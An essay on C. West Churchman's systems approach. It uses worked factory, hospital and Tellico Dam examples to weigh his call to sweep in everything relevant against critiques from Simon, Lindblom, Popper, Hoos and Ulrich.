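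### The environmental fallacy

In *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979), Churchman called attacking a problem head-on within a narrow scope the "environmental fallacy". He said such attempts simply lead to other problems, and that the mind "first builds crisis and then attacks crisis". A blog post, *avoiding environmental fallacy with systems thinking* (2012), defines the fallacy as ignoring or misunderstanding the effects of a system's environment. Its example is the German chemist Alfred Einhorn, who invented Novocaine in 1905 for use in surgery. According to the post, surgeons found it unsuitable and dentists were eager for it, but Einhorn thought drilling teeth too mundane a purpose and kept trying to sell it to surgeons until he died.

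This case is mild because Einhorn mostly defeated his own aim. Churchman worried more about plans that achieve their aim but cause trouble outside it, as the highways do.

Churchman told this part of the book as the story of a "somewhat disgruntled" hero who sees people committing the fallacy everywhere and decides that the cure is to be comprehensive. The hero must never let the wish for clarity, reliable data or academic respectability divert him from what is relevant, even if it is elusive and weakly supported by evidence. Some of this is good advice. A health board that ignores travel time because nobody has recorded it will probably plan badly. But following the advice also means putting weak figures beside strong ones, and a weak figure can be large enough to decide the result.

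### A factory that changes its mind twice

In an example from the 1957 textbook, a team works out the most economic quantity of each product to make, then finds that the factory's equipment can't make those quantities in the time available. Solving this second problem changes the answer to the first.

A hypothetical factory makes several products on the same machines, which workers have to reset whenever they switch products. If the manager orders longer runs of each product, the factory saves $40,000 a year on changeovers, but storing the extra goods costs $65,000. The extra stock also lets the factory keep supplying its customers if raw materials run short later, and the manager values that protection at $50,000.

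| What the manager counts | Effect of this item ($ thousands) | Total so far | Verdict on longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeovers | +40 | +40 | Better |
| Storage as well | −65 | −25 | Worse |
| The stock's value in a shortage as well | +50 | +25 | Better |

The conclusion reverses twice. If the last row is right, a manager who counted only changeovers would have made the right decision, and one who also counted storage would have made the wrong one. The first manager was lucky because the two things she left out nearly cancelled out. The second corrected one omission but not the other, so his error was larger.

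The last row is also the least certain. The manager can look up what changeovers and storage cost, but the value of the stock depends on how likely a shortage is. If a shortage would cost the factory $200,000, the protection is worth $50,000 when the chance of one is one in four, but only $20,000 when it is one in ten, which brings the total to −5. Using the widest boundary therefore makes the decision depend on the figure the manager knows least about.

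Churchman could reply that the manager has not included enough, and that a complete total would be right. That is true by definition, but by his own fourth step nobody can have the complete total. People need to know whether the next thing they include will bring them closer to it, and there is no general rule that it will.

### When a part can safely stand alone

The total effect of a change can be written as

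*W* = *g* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

where *g* is the gain inside the part and each *e* is an effect somewhere else. In the factory, *g* is 40 and the two other effects are −65 and +50. Churchman's third step asks people to consider all the *e* terms before they trust *g*. But they only want to know whether *W* is positive. If somebody can show that the effects elsewhere cannot add up to a loss as large as *g*, the change is an improvement, even if nobody knows exactly what those effects are.

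Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, described the kind of system where people can hope to show this. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system "nearly decomposable" when the connections inside each part are much stronger than the connections between parts. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer.

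Simon concluded that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends only on their overall state. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature an hour from now can ignore the other rooms, while a prediction for next week requires only the average temperature of each room.

Simon also gave a reason to expect many complex systems to be like this. He imagined two watchmakers, each making watches of about a thousand parts. One adds the parts in a single sequence, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time they add a part, the first man takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon thought complex things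 in nature would likewise tend to develop from stable smaller units.

This is a serious answer to Churchman, because it means that a part's dependence on everything else may be too weak to matter. In the emergency department, moving the reception desk probably has little effect on the wards, so the head can judge the change from her own figures. She can't judge a change in how many patients she admits that way, because it does affect the wards. Simon's condition also explains why the highway relieves traffic for the first few months, since houses take years to build. The planners' boundary was good enough for those months, but they used it to plan for a longer period.

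However, Simon's argument about stable units does not show that people have drawn the lines between departments where the connections are weakest. He also uses "weak" to describe how much one part changes another, and a small change can matter a great deal. A factory may release only a trace of a chemical into a river, but if the chemical is poisonous enough, that trace can harm people in the town downstream.

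A freeway and a mental hospital may have almost no physical effect on each other, but if the same state budget pays for both, every dollar spent on one is a dollar the other can't have. Simon's second conclusion helps somewhat, because the freeway planners don't need to know everything about the hospital, only a single overall figure for roughly how much good a dollar does elsewhere. But Churchman's question about whether anyone would use the money well applies to that figure too, and the planners may have to get it from misleading prices.

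### When fixing one fault makes things worse

Economists had worked out a set of conditions that an economy must meet to be as efficient as possible. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of these conditions can't be met, it may be better to depart from the others as well. The remaining conditions can therefore be misleading guides to improving the economy.

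An invented chemical factory shows why. It is the only seller of its product, and to sell *Q* tonnes a day it must charge 100 − *Q* dollars a tonne. Each tonne costs 20 dollars to make, and the smoke from making it does 40 dollars of harm to the neighbours. The net benefit to everyone is the product's value to buyers minus 60 dollars a tonne for production and harm, which comes to 40*Q* − *Q*²/2 dollars a day. This is greatest at 40 tonnes, where it equals 800 dollars.

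This market has two faults. The factory produces too little because it has no competitors, and too much because it pays nothing for its smoke. A government could bring in competitors, tax the smoke at 40 dollars a tonne, or do both. The tax moves money from the factory to the public, so the payment cancels out in the total.

| What the government does | Tonnes a day | Net benefit a day ($) |
|---|---|---|
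| Nothing | 40 | 800 |
| Brings in competitors only | 80 | 0 |
| Taxes the smoke only | 20 | 600 |
| Does both | 40 | 800 |

Each reform is standard advice, but either one alone makes people worse off. With these figures the two faults happen to cancel exactly, because a seller who restricts output also emits less smoke. The manager with the storage costs similarly corrected one of two errors that had been offsetting each other.

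Lipsey and Lancaster's result strongly supports Churchman's second step, because nobody can tell whether competition will improve this market by looking only at competition. It gives less support to his third step. The government has to know about the smoke, but nothing in the example requires it to know about schools or prisons. Nor does it need an exact figure for the harm the smoke does. Without a tax, bringing in competitors raises the net benefit if the smoke does less than 20 dollars of harm per tonne and lowers it if the smoke does more, so an official who can show that the harm is between 5 and 10 dollars can go ahead.

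### Could people work their way up to the whole?

In his talk to the deans, Churchman considered an optimist's view that scientists could start with small problems, avoid irreversible changes that might ruin everything, and take on larger systems as they learned more. He thought the US Department of Defense was a good example. Operations researchers there began with small problems in the field, moved up to departments of the Army and the Air Force, and then to the whole of each service. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later put some of them on a team that studied planning and budgeting for the entire department. But the main problems of American defence lay with the Department of State, so the researchers would have to include that too, and eventually they would reach the United Nations.

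Churchman replied that the optimist assumes the world will keep giving people the chance to understand and improve it, and he wanted evidence for this. Descartes and Leibniz had seen the same problem in the seventeenth century and had looked to God to guarantee that inquiry would not go completely wrong. Churchman said that systems science needed a "Guarantor of Design". He enjoyed the fact that the initials spell "GOD", but insisted that he was serious. His graduate students thought he was joking when he told them that a business school needed a basic course in theology.

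People can manage without a guarantee if they can notice when a step has gone wrong and reverse it, as they often can. If the factory manager shortens the runs because of storage costs and then has nothing to sell during a shortage, he can lengthen them again. But progress is less steady than the optimist suggests. The manager's second estimate was worse than his first, and whichever reform the government chose first would leave people worse off. Small steps are safest when people can undo them and when the harm shows up where somebody is looking, but the chemical factory's accounts will not show the neighbours' coughs, however carefully the factory proceeds.

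### Three claims about boundaries

Churchman's argument runs together three claims, and they are not equally good.

The claim that every boundary is provisional still holds, because whatever people leave out may later prove large enough to change their conclusion. Meadows writes that there is "no single, legitimate boundary to draw around a system". She adds that people have to invent boundaries for clarity and sanity, and that trouble starts when they forget they invented them. A provisional boundary can still be a good one. The department head has far better reasons to ignore the colour of the ambulances than to ignore the ward beds, although new evidence could in principle change her mind about either.

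Widening the boundary often helps, as it would have helped the highway planners, but the factory example shows that it doesn't always. Whether it helps depends on what people bring in, how well they know it, and what they still leave out.

If only the whole can justify a change, and nobody knows the whole, then nobody can justify changing anything. Nobody can justify leaving things alone or spending another year on research either, because those choices also affect the whole. Churchman sometimes accepted something close to this. In *The Systems Approach* he wrote that however anyone solves a systems problem, the solution is "wrong, even dangerously wrong". If that applies to every solution, it doesn't help a planner choose between them.

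His 1967 editorial on wicked problems seems to go further. He used the term for social problems with confusing information, many clients and decision makers whose values conflict, and consequences that nobody can trace. He wrote that whoever tries to tame only part of such a problem is "morally wrong". On the more reasonable reading, the wrong is in letting people believe that the whole problem has been dealt with. Churchman reached the principle from a remark about deceiving people, and taken literally it would condemn the man who mends the prison's heating. His textbook had said ten years earlier that teams can seldom solve the total problem in one project and usually solve its parts in sequence. An analyst who does this and tells the client which parts remain has not deceived anyone.

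A weaker version of the third claim holds. Anyone who calls a change to one part an improvement is also claiming that its effects elsewhere will not outweigh the gain. The department head who moves her reception desk is making such a claim about the wards, even if she has never thought about it. She doesn't have to study the whole hospital to defend the claim, but she should explain why she believes it if a ward sister asks.

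## What are the enemies of the systems approach?

In *The systems approach and its enemies*, Churchman (1979) grouped the enemies under four headings: politics, morality, religion and aesthetics. People who judge a plan on these grounds do not accept the good of the whole system as the standard, so a fuller count of the plan's effects would not answer their objections. A man may refuse to let surgeons dissect his dead brother, for example, and hearing how many patients the research would help may only make him angrier. By contrast, a ward sister who asks what a new reception desk will do to her patients judges the plan in the same way as the department head, and only wants the effects on the wards counted too.

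Ulrich, who was working with Churchman at Berkeley when the book came out, describes its argument in *An Appreciation of C. West Churchman* (1999). He thinks planners are unwise to treat people as irrational for contesting a plan that may affect them. These people have their own kinds of rationality, which are incomplete, as is the planner's. Ulrich concludes that the planner needs a "dialectical framework", a way of arguing with them that lets him see them as "mirrors" of his own failure to grasp the whole.

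Menrva Books, which sells a translation by one of Churchman's former students, describes the enemies as perspectives that the rational terms of systems thinking cannot capture. Planners often try to capture them anyway by adding another variable to the model, and what goes wrong depends on which enemy is involved.

### Politics

Someone who judges politically asks who will unite around an issue and whether they can win. Campaigners usually need a single demand, because few people will turn out to support a balanced programme. A planner who considers the whole system wants to weigh all the claims against each other before anyone acts. To a campaigner, this looks like a way of handing the decision to whoever does the weighing.

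In 1978 Churchman wrote a paper on endangered species for the US Fish and Wildlife Service. That year the Supreme Court ruled that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, could not finish Tellico Dam, because the reservoir would destroy the habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials with the power to exempt such projects. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. The dam was almost complete, but the committee found that its benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. Tennessee's members of Congress then got an exemption into a spending bill, and by the end of the year the reservoir was filling.

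A planner might allow for politics by putting the chance of approval at 60 per cent and multiplying the expected benefits by 0.6. This treats politics like the weather, but campaigners can react to a forecast. If the agency publishes its estimate that the valley's farmers will give in, the farmers may unite in response. The planner also assumes that the purpose of the dam is settled, when people may be fighting over that purpose.

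Planners need not admire their enemies. The committee judged that the politicians had rescued a bad project, but too few members of Congress cared about its assessment to stop the dam. *Books*, a page of book notices at the University of York, describes Churchman's book as a warning to planners that their designs will stay "largely unimplemented" until they consider them from a "nonplanning point of view".

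### Morality

Someone making a moral judgment asks whether an act is right, or whether somebody is owed it, and may be sure of the answer without knowing all the consequences. Churchman had been working on this conflict for a decade before the book. *Morality and Planning* (Churchman, 1969) opens with the "growing dissent" of the time. In a later passage that Ulrich quotes, Churchman says that planners should start from moral outrage and say that "kids are starving in great numbers, damn it all!" before they ask for a precise definition of malnutrition.

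Moral rules also forbid things, and a planner can easily lose a prohibition by counting it as a cost. Suppose a hospital could find out whether a cheaper drug works by giving it to 200 patients without telling them. The answer would save $3 million. The hospital's planner knows that deceiving patients is wrong, so she enters it as a cost of $10,000 per patient, or $2 million altogether. The trial now shows a net gain of $1 million and goes ahead, even though the rule she was trying to include forbids experimenting on people without their consent.

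She could raise the fee to $20,000 a patient. That would stop this trial, but not one worth $5 million, and however high she sets the fee, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. If she makes the fee infinite, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance that a clerk loses a consent form also becomes infinitely bad. Nearly every way of running a hospital carries some chance like that, so she can no longer use her figures to work out which is better.

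A more careful planner would rule out the trial instead of counting the deception as a cost. That is much better, but the "dual" technique, which puts a figure on each constraint, would still show that the consent rule costs the hospital $3 million, and in a bad year somebody will ask whether the hospital can relax it. Nobody could settle that question from the model, because it contains the rule but none of the reasons for it, so the rule is safe only as long as people who care about those reasons refuse to break it.

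A planner may reply that nearly everyone will set a duty aside when enough is at stake. Most people would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if they had to take an injured stranger to hospital. But they would still owe the friend an explanation, and perhaps an apology, whereas someone who has paid a fee owes nothing further. Treating a duty as a cost therefore leaves out what the person who broke it has to do afterwards.

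### Religion

A religious person may ask what is holy, or what the living owe to God or to the dead. She may well believe in a whole that includes everything, yet deny that it is for people to redesign. When Churchman told the cathedral deans that systems science needed a "Guarantor of Design", a believer could have agreed with him and concluded that God was responsible for the design and that her own duty was to keep the commandments.

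The Tellico reservoir was going to flood the sites of old Cherokee towns and burial grounds. A group of Cherokee sued to stop it, arguing that this would violate their freedom of religion. They lost, and in 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the decision because the plaintiffs had not shown that the valley was central or indispensable to their religious observances. The judges had some reason to want such a test, since any believer could otherwise veto any use of public land. But the test measures how much religious activity takes place at a site, and a grave can be sacred to people who seldom visit it.

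Planners can apply a similar test by asking people how much money they would accept for the loss of the valley, then entering the total as a cost of the dam. Some people will refuse to name a sum. Analysts call these refusals "protest" answers and often drop them from the calculation because they have no figure to enter, so the average comes entirely from people who were willing to sell. The man who refused to let surgeons have his brother's body would also be giving a protest answer. Churchman published a paper called "Willingness to pay and morality" in 1975, also for the Fish and Wildlife Service.

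### Aesthetics

Someone who judges aesthetically responds to a particular thing, such as one river or street, and to what it is like to be there. She distrusts planning for the whole because planners have to compare things, which requires describing them by what they have in common. Churchman had already warned, in his work on measurement, that nobody can reach a unique individual by adding finer categories.

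The Little Tennessee was a fast, cold river where people fished for trout, and the Authority counted recreation on the new lake as one of the dam's benefits. Suppose the lake would attract 20,000 visits a year and the river attracts 8,000. If the planner simply counts visits, he will favor the lake. If he decides that a visit to the river is worth three to the lake, the river's total rises to 24,000 and he will favor the river, but a lake that would attract 25,000 visits would still outrank it. Whatever weight he chooses, he is treating the river as a source of recreation that some other place could provide.

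People who love rivers may still want him to use the weight. If his analysis gives the river no value, any lake will score higher, and a crude figure might save the river. They can reasonably give him the figure to win while still believing that it misdescribes what they are trying to save.

The same kind of judgment applies to plans. A new housing estate may meet every target for space, light and parking and still be a place where nobody wants to spend an evening. If the planner adds a target for "attractiveness", the estate may meet it with a row of flowerpots and still be uninviting.

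### Being one's own enemy

"Enemy" sounds like an insult. *The Systems Approach and its Enemies Helps Us Find the Morality*, by Ing, excerpts a 2006 chapter by John van Gigch, who notes that some sources distinguish an enemy, who is a hated opponent, from an adversary, who comes "from another direction" and need not be hated. By that distinction, "adversary" would suit Churchman's attitude better, since he thought some of these critics were right. But "enemy" is a useful reminder that these people may want the plan to fail. A planner who sees them only as interested parties may expect a seat on the advisory committee to satisfy them.

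Churchman had prepared for this in the maxims that close *The Systems Approach* (1968). In one, quoted on Wikiquote, he says that a systems approach begins "when first you see the world through the eyes of another". The next is that every world view is terribly restricted. A planner who followed only the first maxim might try to collect every viewpoint, but by the second, each would be as partial as her own. The views also conflict, so she would have to use some view of her own to decide how to combine them.

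Belshaw, in *TB871*, a series of study notes, takes his title from Churchman's last maxim, that the systems approach is "not a bad idea", which is modest praise from one of its founders. A page or two earlier, in a passage that Ulrich quotes, Churchman said that the ultimate meaning of the approach lay in "the creation of a theory of deception", an understanding of how people can be deceived about their world. CSL4D (2022), in *THE origins of THE systems approach*, a blog on Churchman's work, finds practically the whole of his later approach implicit in the 1968 book. The maxims are good evidence for this, though the book did not yet give the four enemies their own place in the argument.

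The later book adds that planners should take the enemy's standpoint towards their own work. A planner at Tellico who asked how the Cherokee value the valley would learn something about them, which he could put in his report before carrying on. If he asked instead how he looks to a woman whose great-grandparents lie under his reservoir, he would learn something about himself, perhaps that he moves other people's dead and records it as a cost of site preparation. *Be your enemy* (Bausch, 2006) describes Churchman as a very personal writer who studied how philosophers had pursued knowledge partly to find out how he could become a good inquirer himself, so such a question would have been a natural part of his work.

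A planner can easily do a bad job of imagining his enemy, because he supplies both sides of the argument and tends to think of objections he can answer. He needs actual opponents, who can tell him when he has misunderstood them. Midgley included street children in his planning project for a similar reason.

### Can an inquiry include what refuses to be included?

Churchman told planners to sweep in whatever was relevant. The objection from the enemies is that some things become something else when a planner includes them, as the rule about consent became a fee. Churchman held both positions, and people have interpreted how they relate in different ways.

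On one reading, the enemies mark the limits of sweeping in. If they were only a limit, however, a planner could leave them out and get on with his model, which Churchman plainly did not want. The reading still fits the advice to adopt a nonplanning point of view and the idea that systems thinking cannot capture these perspectives. Ulrich also supports it in *Can We Secure Future-Responsive Management Through Systems Thinking and Design?* (1994), where he writes that no conceivable systems approach can remove the difficulties of managing with the future in mind, though people can try to understand them and "face them self-critically".

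Others treat the enemies as a further stage of sweeping in. The catalogue of sciences that Churchman took from Singer supports this view, since it ends with ethics. In 1982 he was still telling planners to sweep in the political causes of bad prisons. The preface to van Gigch and McIntyre-Mills's *Wisdom, Knowledge, and Management* (2006) presents a far-reaching version of this view. It lists seven kinds of specialist that complex problems require, from the manager up to the ethicist, and describes a "systemic rationality" that includes the rationalities of all seven.

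An organisation could readily use such a list. But its politician is there to "obtain and broker consensus", so he works for the plan, unlike a campaigner who wants to stop it. The ethicist sets the standards for decisions, so she can at least forbid something. The list includes politics and morality in forms that an organisation can employ, but it has no priest or poet to represent religion and aesthetics, the two enemies that would be hardest to employ.

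Ulrich's "dialectical framework" suggests instead that planners and their enemies are partners in a dispute that never ends. Each side shows the other what it has missed, and neither absorbs the other. The maxim about restricted world views supports this reading, since it implies that nobody can declare the dispute over. So does Churchman's remark in 1982 that "thought likes solutions, wisdom abhors them". This reading also extends the dissent Churchman wanted within science to people outside it.

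He seems to have tried to work this way himself. In 1976 the journal *Design Methods and Theories* printed Churchman's *Morality and Planning* with four responses, including "A Planner's Rejoinder" by Richard Meier. Charles Christenson later wrote a critique of the 1979 book. Churchman replied in the *Journal of Enterprise Management* in 1981, together with Ulrich and Thomas Cowan, one of the four respondents from 1976. In the title, they call their three-page reply a "counterpoint" and "a dialogue", which shows how they wanted to conduct the argument but not whether they met Christenson's objections.

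These were also disputes among colleagues. Three of the four respondents in 1976 worked at universities and the other at a firm called Syntropy Associates. Churchman was the guest editor and wrote the preface, the main paper and a closing piece called "End". Someone trying to save a valley from a dam would not have recognised this as meeting the enemy. She might also resent being called a mirror, since she wants to stop the dam rather than improve the planner's self-knowledge.

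The idea of an unending dispute still fits the overall evidence best, but it depends on planners being unable to absorb every objection. If a planner could translate every objection into his own terms without losing any of its meaning, he would have no reason to keep listening to the people who made it.

The conflict with sweeping in is also narrower than it looks, because a planner can include something in two ways. He can find out that there are graves in the valley and that the descendants forbid anyone to disturb them, or he can enter the graves in his total at $4 million. Not knowing about the graves or the prohibition is a factual mistake of the kind that sweeping in should correct. The enemies object mainly to putting a price on the graves, so he can follow Churchman's advice on sweeping in and still respect the descendants' refusal. Even finding out can do harm, though, if he does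 it by asking a widow how much money she would accept to let the graves be disturbed.

Somebody still has to decide whether to flood the valley, and that person will either respect the refusal or override it, even if nobody wrote down a figure. If the table includes the $4 million, she can defend her decision by pointing to the total. Without that figure, she has to tell the descendants why she thought the dam mattered more than their dead, and they can tell her what is wrong with her reason.

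Enemies of the systems approach can be wrong. In Ulrich's account, they fail to be comprehensive just as the planner does. People have banded together to keep black children out of white schools, and have claimed moral, religious and even aesthetic grounds for it. A planner who considered a desegregation plan from their point of view would learn why they were going to fight it, but she would have no reason to drop the plan.

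### Are there only four?

Churchman's admirers have wanted to change his list of enemies. Van Gigch and McIntyre-Mills's volume includes a chapter by van Gigch on "enlarging Churchman's circle of enemies" and another by J. E. Yu on making friends of them. In *Systemic Intervention*, Midgley instead uses "enemies" for mechanism, reductionism and subject/object dualism. These are, roughly, the beliefs that the world works like a machine, that people can explain a whole by explaining its parts, and that observers stand apart from what they observe. A systems thinker can hope to refute these philosophical positions, but not the kind of enemy Churchman meant, such as a love of rivers.

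Ulrich also mentions scholars who rejected the quest for comprehensive rationality, including Karl Popper, Friedrich Hayek, Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom. They were opponents too, but their objections differed from those of the four enemies. Lindblom recommended small adjustments to existing policy and Hayek recommended markets, largely on the grounds that these work better than central plans. Planners can answer that argument with evidence about results, but evidence that the plan works would not meet the four enemies' objection.

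If that is the test, the four headings overlap a good deal. The Cherokee who sued over Tellico made a religious claim, but they could also have said that the government had wronged them or that the valley was beautiful. Like Singer's catalogue of sciences, the headings are more useful as reminders than as a classification.

At least one more enemy also meets the test. An example is a mother who asks for the last intensive care bed for her own son. She is not campaigning for anything, and she may accept that the child in the next room has a better claim to it. She may even think the doctors would be wrong to agree. She asks anyway because he is her son. Anyone who has planned a hospital will have met parents like her, but Churchman's headings have no obvious place for them.

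## How can anyone act if inquiry has no natural end?

Singer's method includes no test for when an inquiry is finished, but a health board that has to set its budget by March can't wait. Critics have said that this kind of inquiry is circular, costs too much, gives planners too much power, and amounts to telling people to be rational. Ulrich and Midgley both changed Churchman's approach so that people could stop inquiring without pretending to have finished.

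### The circle between models and information

Churchman pointed out in 1966 that planners need sound information to build a model, but need the model to know which information is sound. He thought model builders missed this because they spoke of "states of Nature", as if they could ask Nature any question and feed the answer into a computer.

Suppose a small hospital spends $6,000 a night on its emergency department, and its records show twelve patients a night, at $500 each. A larger hospital could treat them for $200 each, so closing the department at night would save $3,600. But only a junior doctor works there at night, and people may have learned to stay away. If adding a senior doctor for $2,000 a night would bring in forty patients, each would cost $200, and sending them to the larger hospital would save nothing. The records are accurate, but the board can't tell from them whether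 only twelve people a night need care or whether others stay away because they expect too little from the department.

The circle isn't hopeless, because the board doesn't need a complete picture of the district before it can trust any figure. It can start by guessing that people stay away, ask family doctors how many patients turn up in the morning after waiting all night, and revise the guess. The ammunition testers also started with a rough model of the barrel and corrected it. But the board won't find its mistake by counting the twelve patients again, so somebody has to think of the other explanation.

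Practical people told Churchman that planners should begin with what is feasible and let experience correct their wrong guesses. He mentions a then-recent proposal for a California information system, whose planners had not asked whether the state really needed educational records or a Department of Motor Vehicles. "Feasible" means "capable of being done", so the advice is to do what can be done, which is correct because it is empty. In some ways he preferred "do what is incapable of being done". Mathematicians call a plan feasible if it meets all the constraints, but by that definition doing nothing is often feasible. Practical people really mean a plan that others will accept. That is political advice, and possibly bad, since politicians who try to avoid controversy are sometimes very bad at their job. Churchman also didn't believe that agreement prevents stupidity, because he had sat through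 many faculty meetings that ended with "I think we can all agree".

Churchman's criticism of the word "feasible" was fair, but he was unfair to the advice to start somewhere and correct mistakes, which is what Singer recommended for measurement. Churchman's better point was that planners have to find out what they can try without doing irreversible damage, and calling a plan feasible doesn't help them do that.

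Churchman's own remedy was for planners to stop hiding their disagreements. He regarded a large model as a story about the world, and saw no reason why every model builder should tell the same story. Operations researchers argue fiercely within their teams but settle on one model before they brief the decision maker, who never hears the argument. Churchman proposed building two models of whether the United States should stay in Vietnam. One team would interpret all the data to show that the current policy was correct, and the other to show that it was incorrect. The listeners would decide which to accept, if either. He wanted people to try the same thing in education, health, urban development and the war on poverty.

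Richard Mason, who had studied with Churchman, turned this idea into a method for business planning. In a 1969 paper, he described showing managers their company's plan alongside a counterplan, both argued from the same data, so they could see which assumptions accounted for the difference. In a 1986 experiment with business students, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups who argued from opposed positions made better recommendations than groups who worked towards consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, which may explain why the method isn't more popular.

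Rival models help with the circle because each exposes the assumptions behind the other's facts. If the hospital board had heard both accounts of the night department, it would have known to ask about the patients who stay away. But both models can contain the same mistake. Two American models of Vietnam might well have both been built on the assumption that the only question was what was good for the United States. Whoever commissions the models also chooses which two accounts the listeners hear.

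Churchman ended with a standard he took from Singer, that people have done the best inquiry can do once they have exposed a conclusion to the most severe test they can imagine. This at least allows an inquiry to end, but people with little imagination will meet the standard sooner because the tests they imagine are less severe.

### Small steps and good enough answers

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that nobody could plan in the way textbooks recommended. An official setting inflation policy would have to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then work out how every possible policy would affect each one. Real officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, consider only the differences, and expect to return to the problem later. Because each step is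 small, they can better predict what will follow and can correct a mistake before it does much harm.

People can also agree on a step without agreeing on the reasons for it. In Lindblom's example, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare system, while conservatives wanted to extend it to reduce union demands for private pensions.

Lindblom thought that society could still attend to what an individual official ignored, because most interests had some agency or pressure group to watch over them, and these groups would correct one another's omissions. He argued that this often took better account of everyone's values than any single attempt to consider everything. He was therefore offering a less demanding way to achieve what Churchman wanted.

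Lindblom's method works badly for people who have no group to watch over them, and he did not claim that every interest had a powerful one. The children in Midgley's street project had concerns that even the professionals whose job was to help them would probably have missed. Small steps also keep officials close to existing policy, and Lindblom admitted that they might overlook an excellent policy only because no chain of small steps led to it. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that the method suits places where people are broadly satisfied with present policies, and where neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change quickly. An official who follows the method for long enough could come to believe that whenever it is not necessary to change, it is necessary not to change. Churchman's 1966 paper mentions somebody who wrote this on the wall of the Berkeley Faculty Club.

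Because inquiry takes time and effort, Herbert Simon proposed "satisficing", which means searching until an option is good enough. In a 1955 paper, he imagined someone selling a house who sets a new minimum price each day and sells once an offer beats it. People's standards tend to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon contrasted searching a haystack for the sharpest needle with searching for one sharp enough to sew with.

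The head of the emergency department could use Simon's rule to choose a staff rota by adopting the first one that achieves an average wait she accepts, such as forty minutes. But the rule doesn't specify whether the wait starts at the hospital door. She could also look for a good enough definition of waiting, but hers may not be good enough for a patient who spends an hour on buses. Simon's rule limits how long people search, while Churchman was more concerned with what they search for. She can follow both by taking the first satisfactory rota and letting people challenge what she means by "satisfactory".

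### Planning for a whole society

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to any attempt to plan a whole society. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can study a whole, if that means everything about a thing, because every description is selective. His practical argument was that small changes make it easier to learn from mistakes. A government that introduces a new kind of health insurance can see how it works and repair it. If the government changes everything at once, it can't tell which change caused which result, and it will face so many surprises that it has to improvise small repairs anyway.

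Such a government also needs a lot of power, and people who fear it may not say what is going wrong. Popper pointed out that power is easy to centralise, but nobody can centralise all the knowledge spread across many people's minds.

A planner can think about the entire hospital without redesigning it, and may then move only one desk. Churchman also wanted planners to have opponents, and the "most severe test" he took from Singer is close to Popper's own view that a theory becomes acceptable by surviving serious attempts to refute it. But Churchman did not always separate considering the whole from redesigning it. He made the mistake Popper had warned about when he concluded that anyone who designs an inquiring system ends up designing the whole social system.

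The sociologist Ida Hoos worked in the same Berkeley laboratory as Churchman, with money from the same NASA grant. *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (Hoos, 1967) describes what happened when California hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transport and information handling, and later welfare. Governor Edmund Brown had suggested that the know-how for putting a man on the moon might help fathers get to work on time. The company that studied crime had six months to complete its study.

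Hoos found that the analyst's idea of what a system was for often shaped the whole study, including whose costs and benefits counted. The analysts were not always the right people to decide this. A team of five might include a "demography specialist" whose knowledge came at best from an undergraduate minor. She remarked that nobody would let ornithologists design a bomber just because some had taken courses in aerodynamics. Some teams also ignored the experts they consulted and mistook their own ignorance for objectivity.

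Few people had much reason to complain. A company had fulfilled its contract once it delivered the report, and if the client was disappointed, the company could call the report a "first cut" and ask for another contract. Officials praised the studies in public because criticism would reflect badly on whoever had commissioned them. An official could also use a study to put off a problem without anyone accusing him of delay.

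Hoos said it was too early for firm conclusions and reported that the studies varied greatly in quality. Engineers were better equipped to study waste and transport, where they had relevant experience. Many of the failures she described came from sweeping in too little, because the analysts had left out what specialists knew. Churchman could have accepted her remedy, which was to use teams from many disciplines and have officials state their own objectives. She still hoped that systems analysis might lead to a "creative synthesis".

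But she also found analysts who swept in too much. Engineers designing information systems tended to include all available data in case it became useful. She feared a national system holding each person's religion, politics, school grades and medical history, which officials could use to label someone a potential criminal. She cited Thomas Cowan, who later debated planning with Churchman, on the value of deliberately forgetting some information. A wider inquiry can harm the people it studies, and Churchman's advice to bring in whatever is relevant doesn't account for this.

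### Does "consider everything relevant" say anything?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi complains instead that *The Systems Approach* doesn't distinguish the systems approach from the rational approach in general, because nobody recommends ignoring relevant things, and especially since Churchman is frank about how hard it is to decide what is relevant. Shalizi still recommends the book in his online notebook *General Systems Theory* (1997), and thinks Churchman was wise to put considering everything relevant ahead of the mathematics.

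Churchman complained that "do what is feasible" is correct but unhelpful advice. The same is true of telling a planner to consider everything relevant. If "everything" means the whole system, every planner fails to follow the advice, so nobody can use it to tell a careful inquiry from a careless one.

This is a fair judgment of the slogan, but Churchman also recommended specific practices that a rational person might not follow. A businesswoman can be rational in the ordinary sense if she takes her aims as given and finds the cheapest way to achieve them. She doesn't have to measure more finely when everyone agrees with her, pay for a second model that contradicts her own, or ask who ought to benefit from her business. Following Churchman's advice would change what she does, but she couldn't use it to decide when she had done enough to act.

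### Ulrich: stopping in the open

Ulrich's solution was to stop treating comprehensiveness as achievable. In *Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective* (1993), he calls it a necessary idea that nobody can realise. Anyone who believes they have realised it ends up claiming to know better than everybody else, a danger he thought environmentalists did not always notice.

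The philosopher Hans Albert argued in 1968 that someone who is asked to justify everything can keep giving reasons forever, go round in a circle, or break off at some point. Churchman's widening leads to the endless series of reasons, and his problem with models and information is a circle. Ulrich accepted that people have to break off somewhere. He calls these points "justification break-offs" and holds that every argument for a plan has them.

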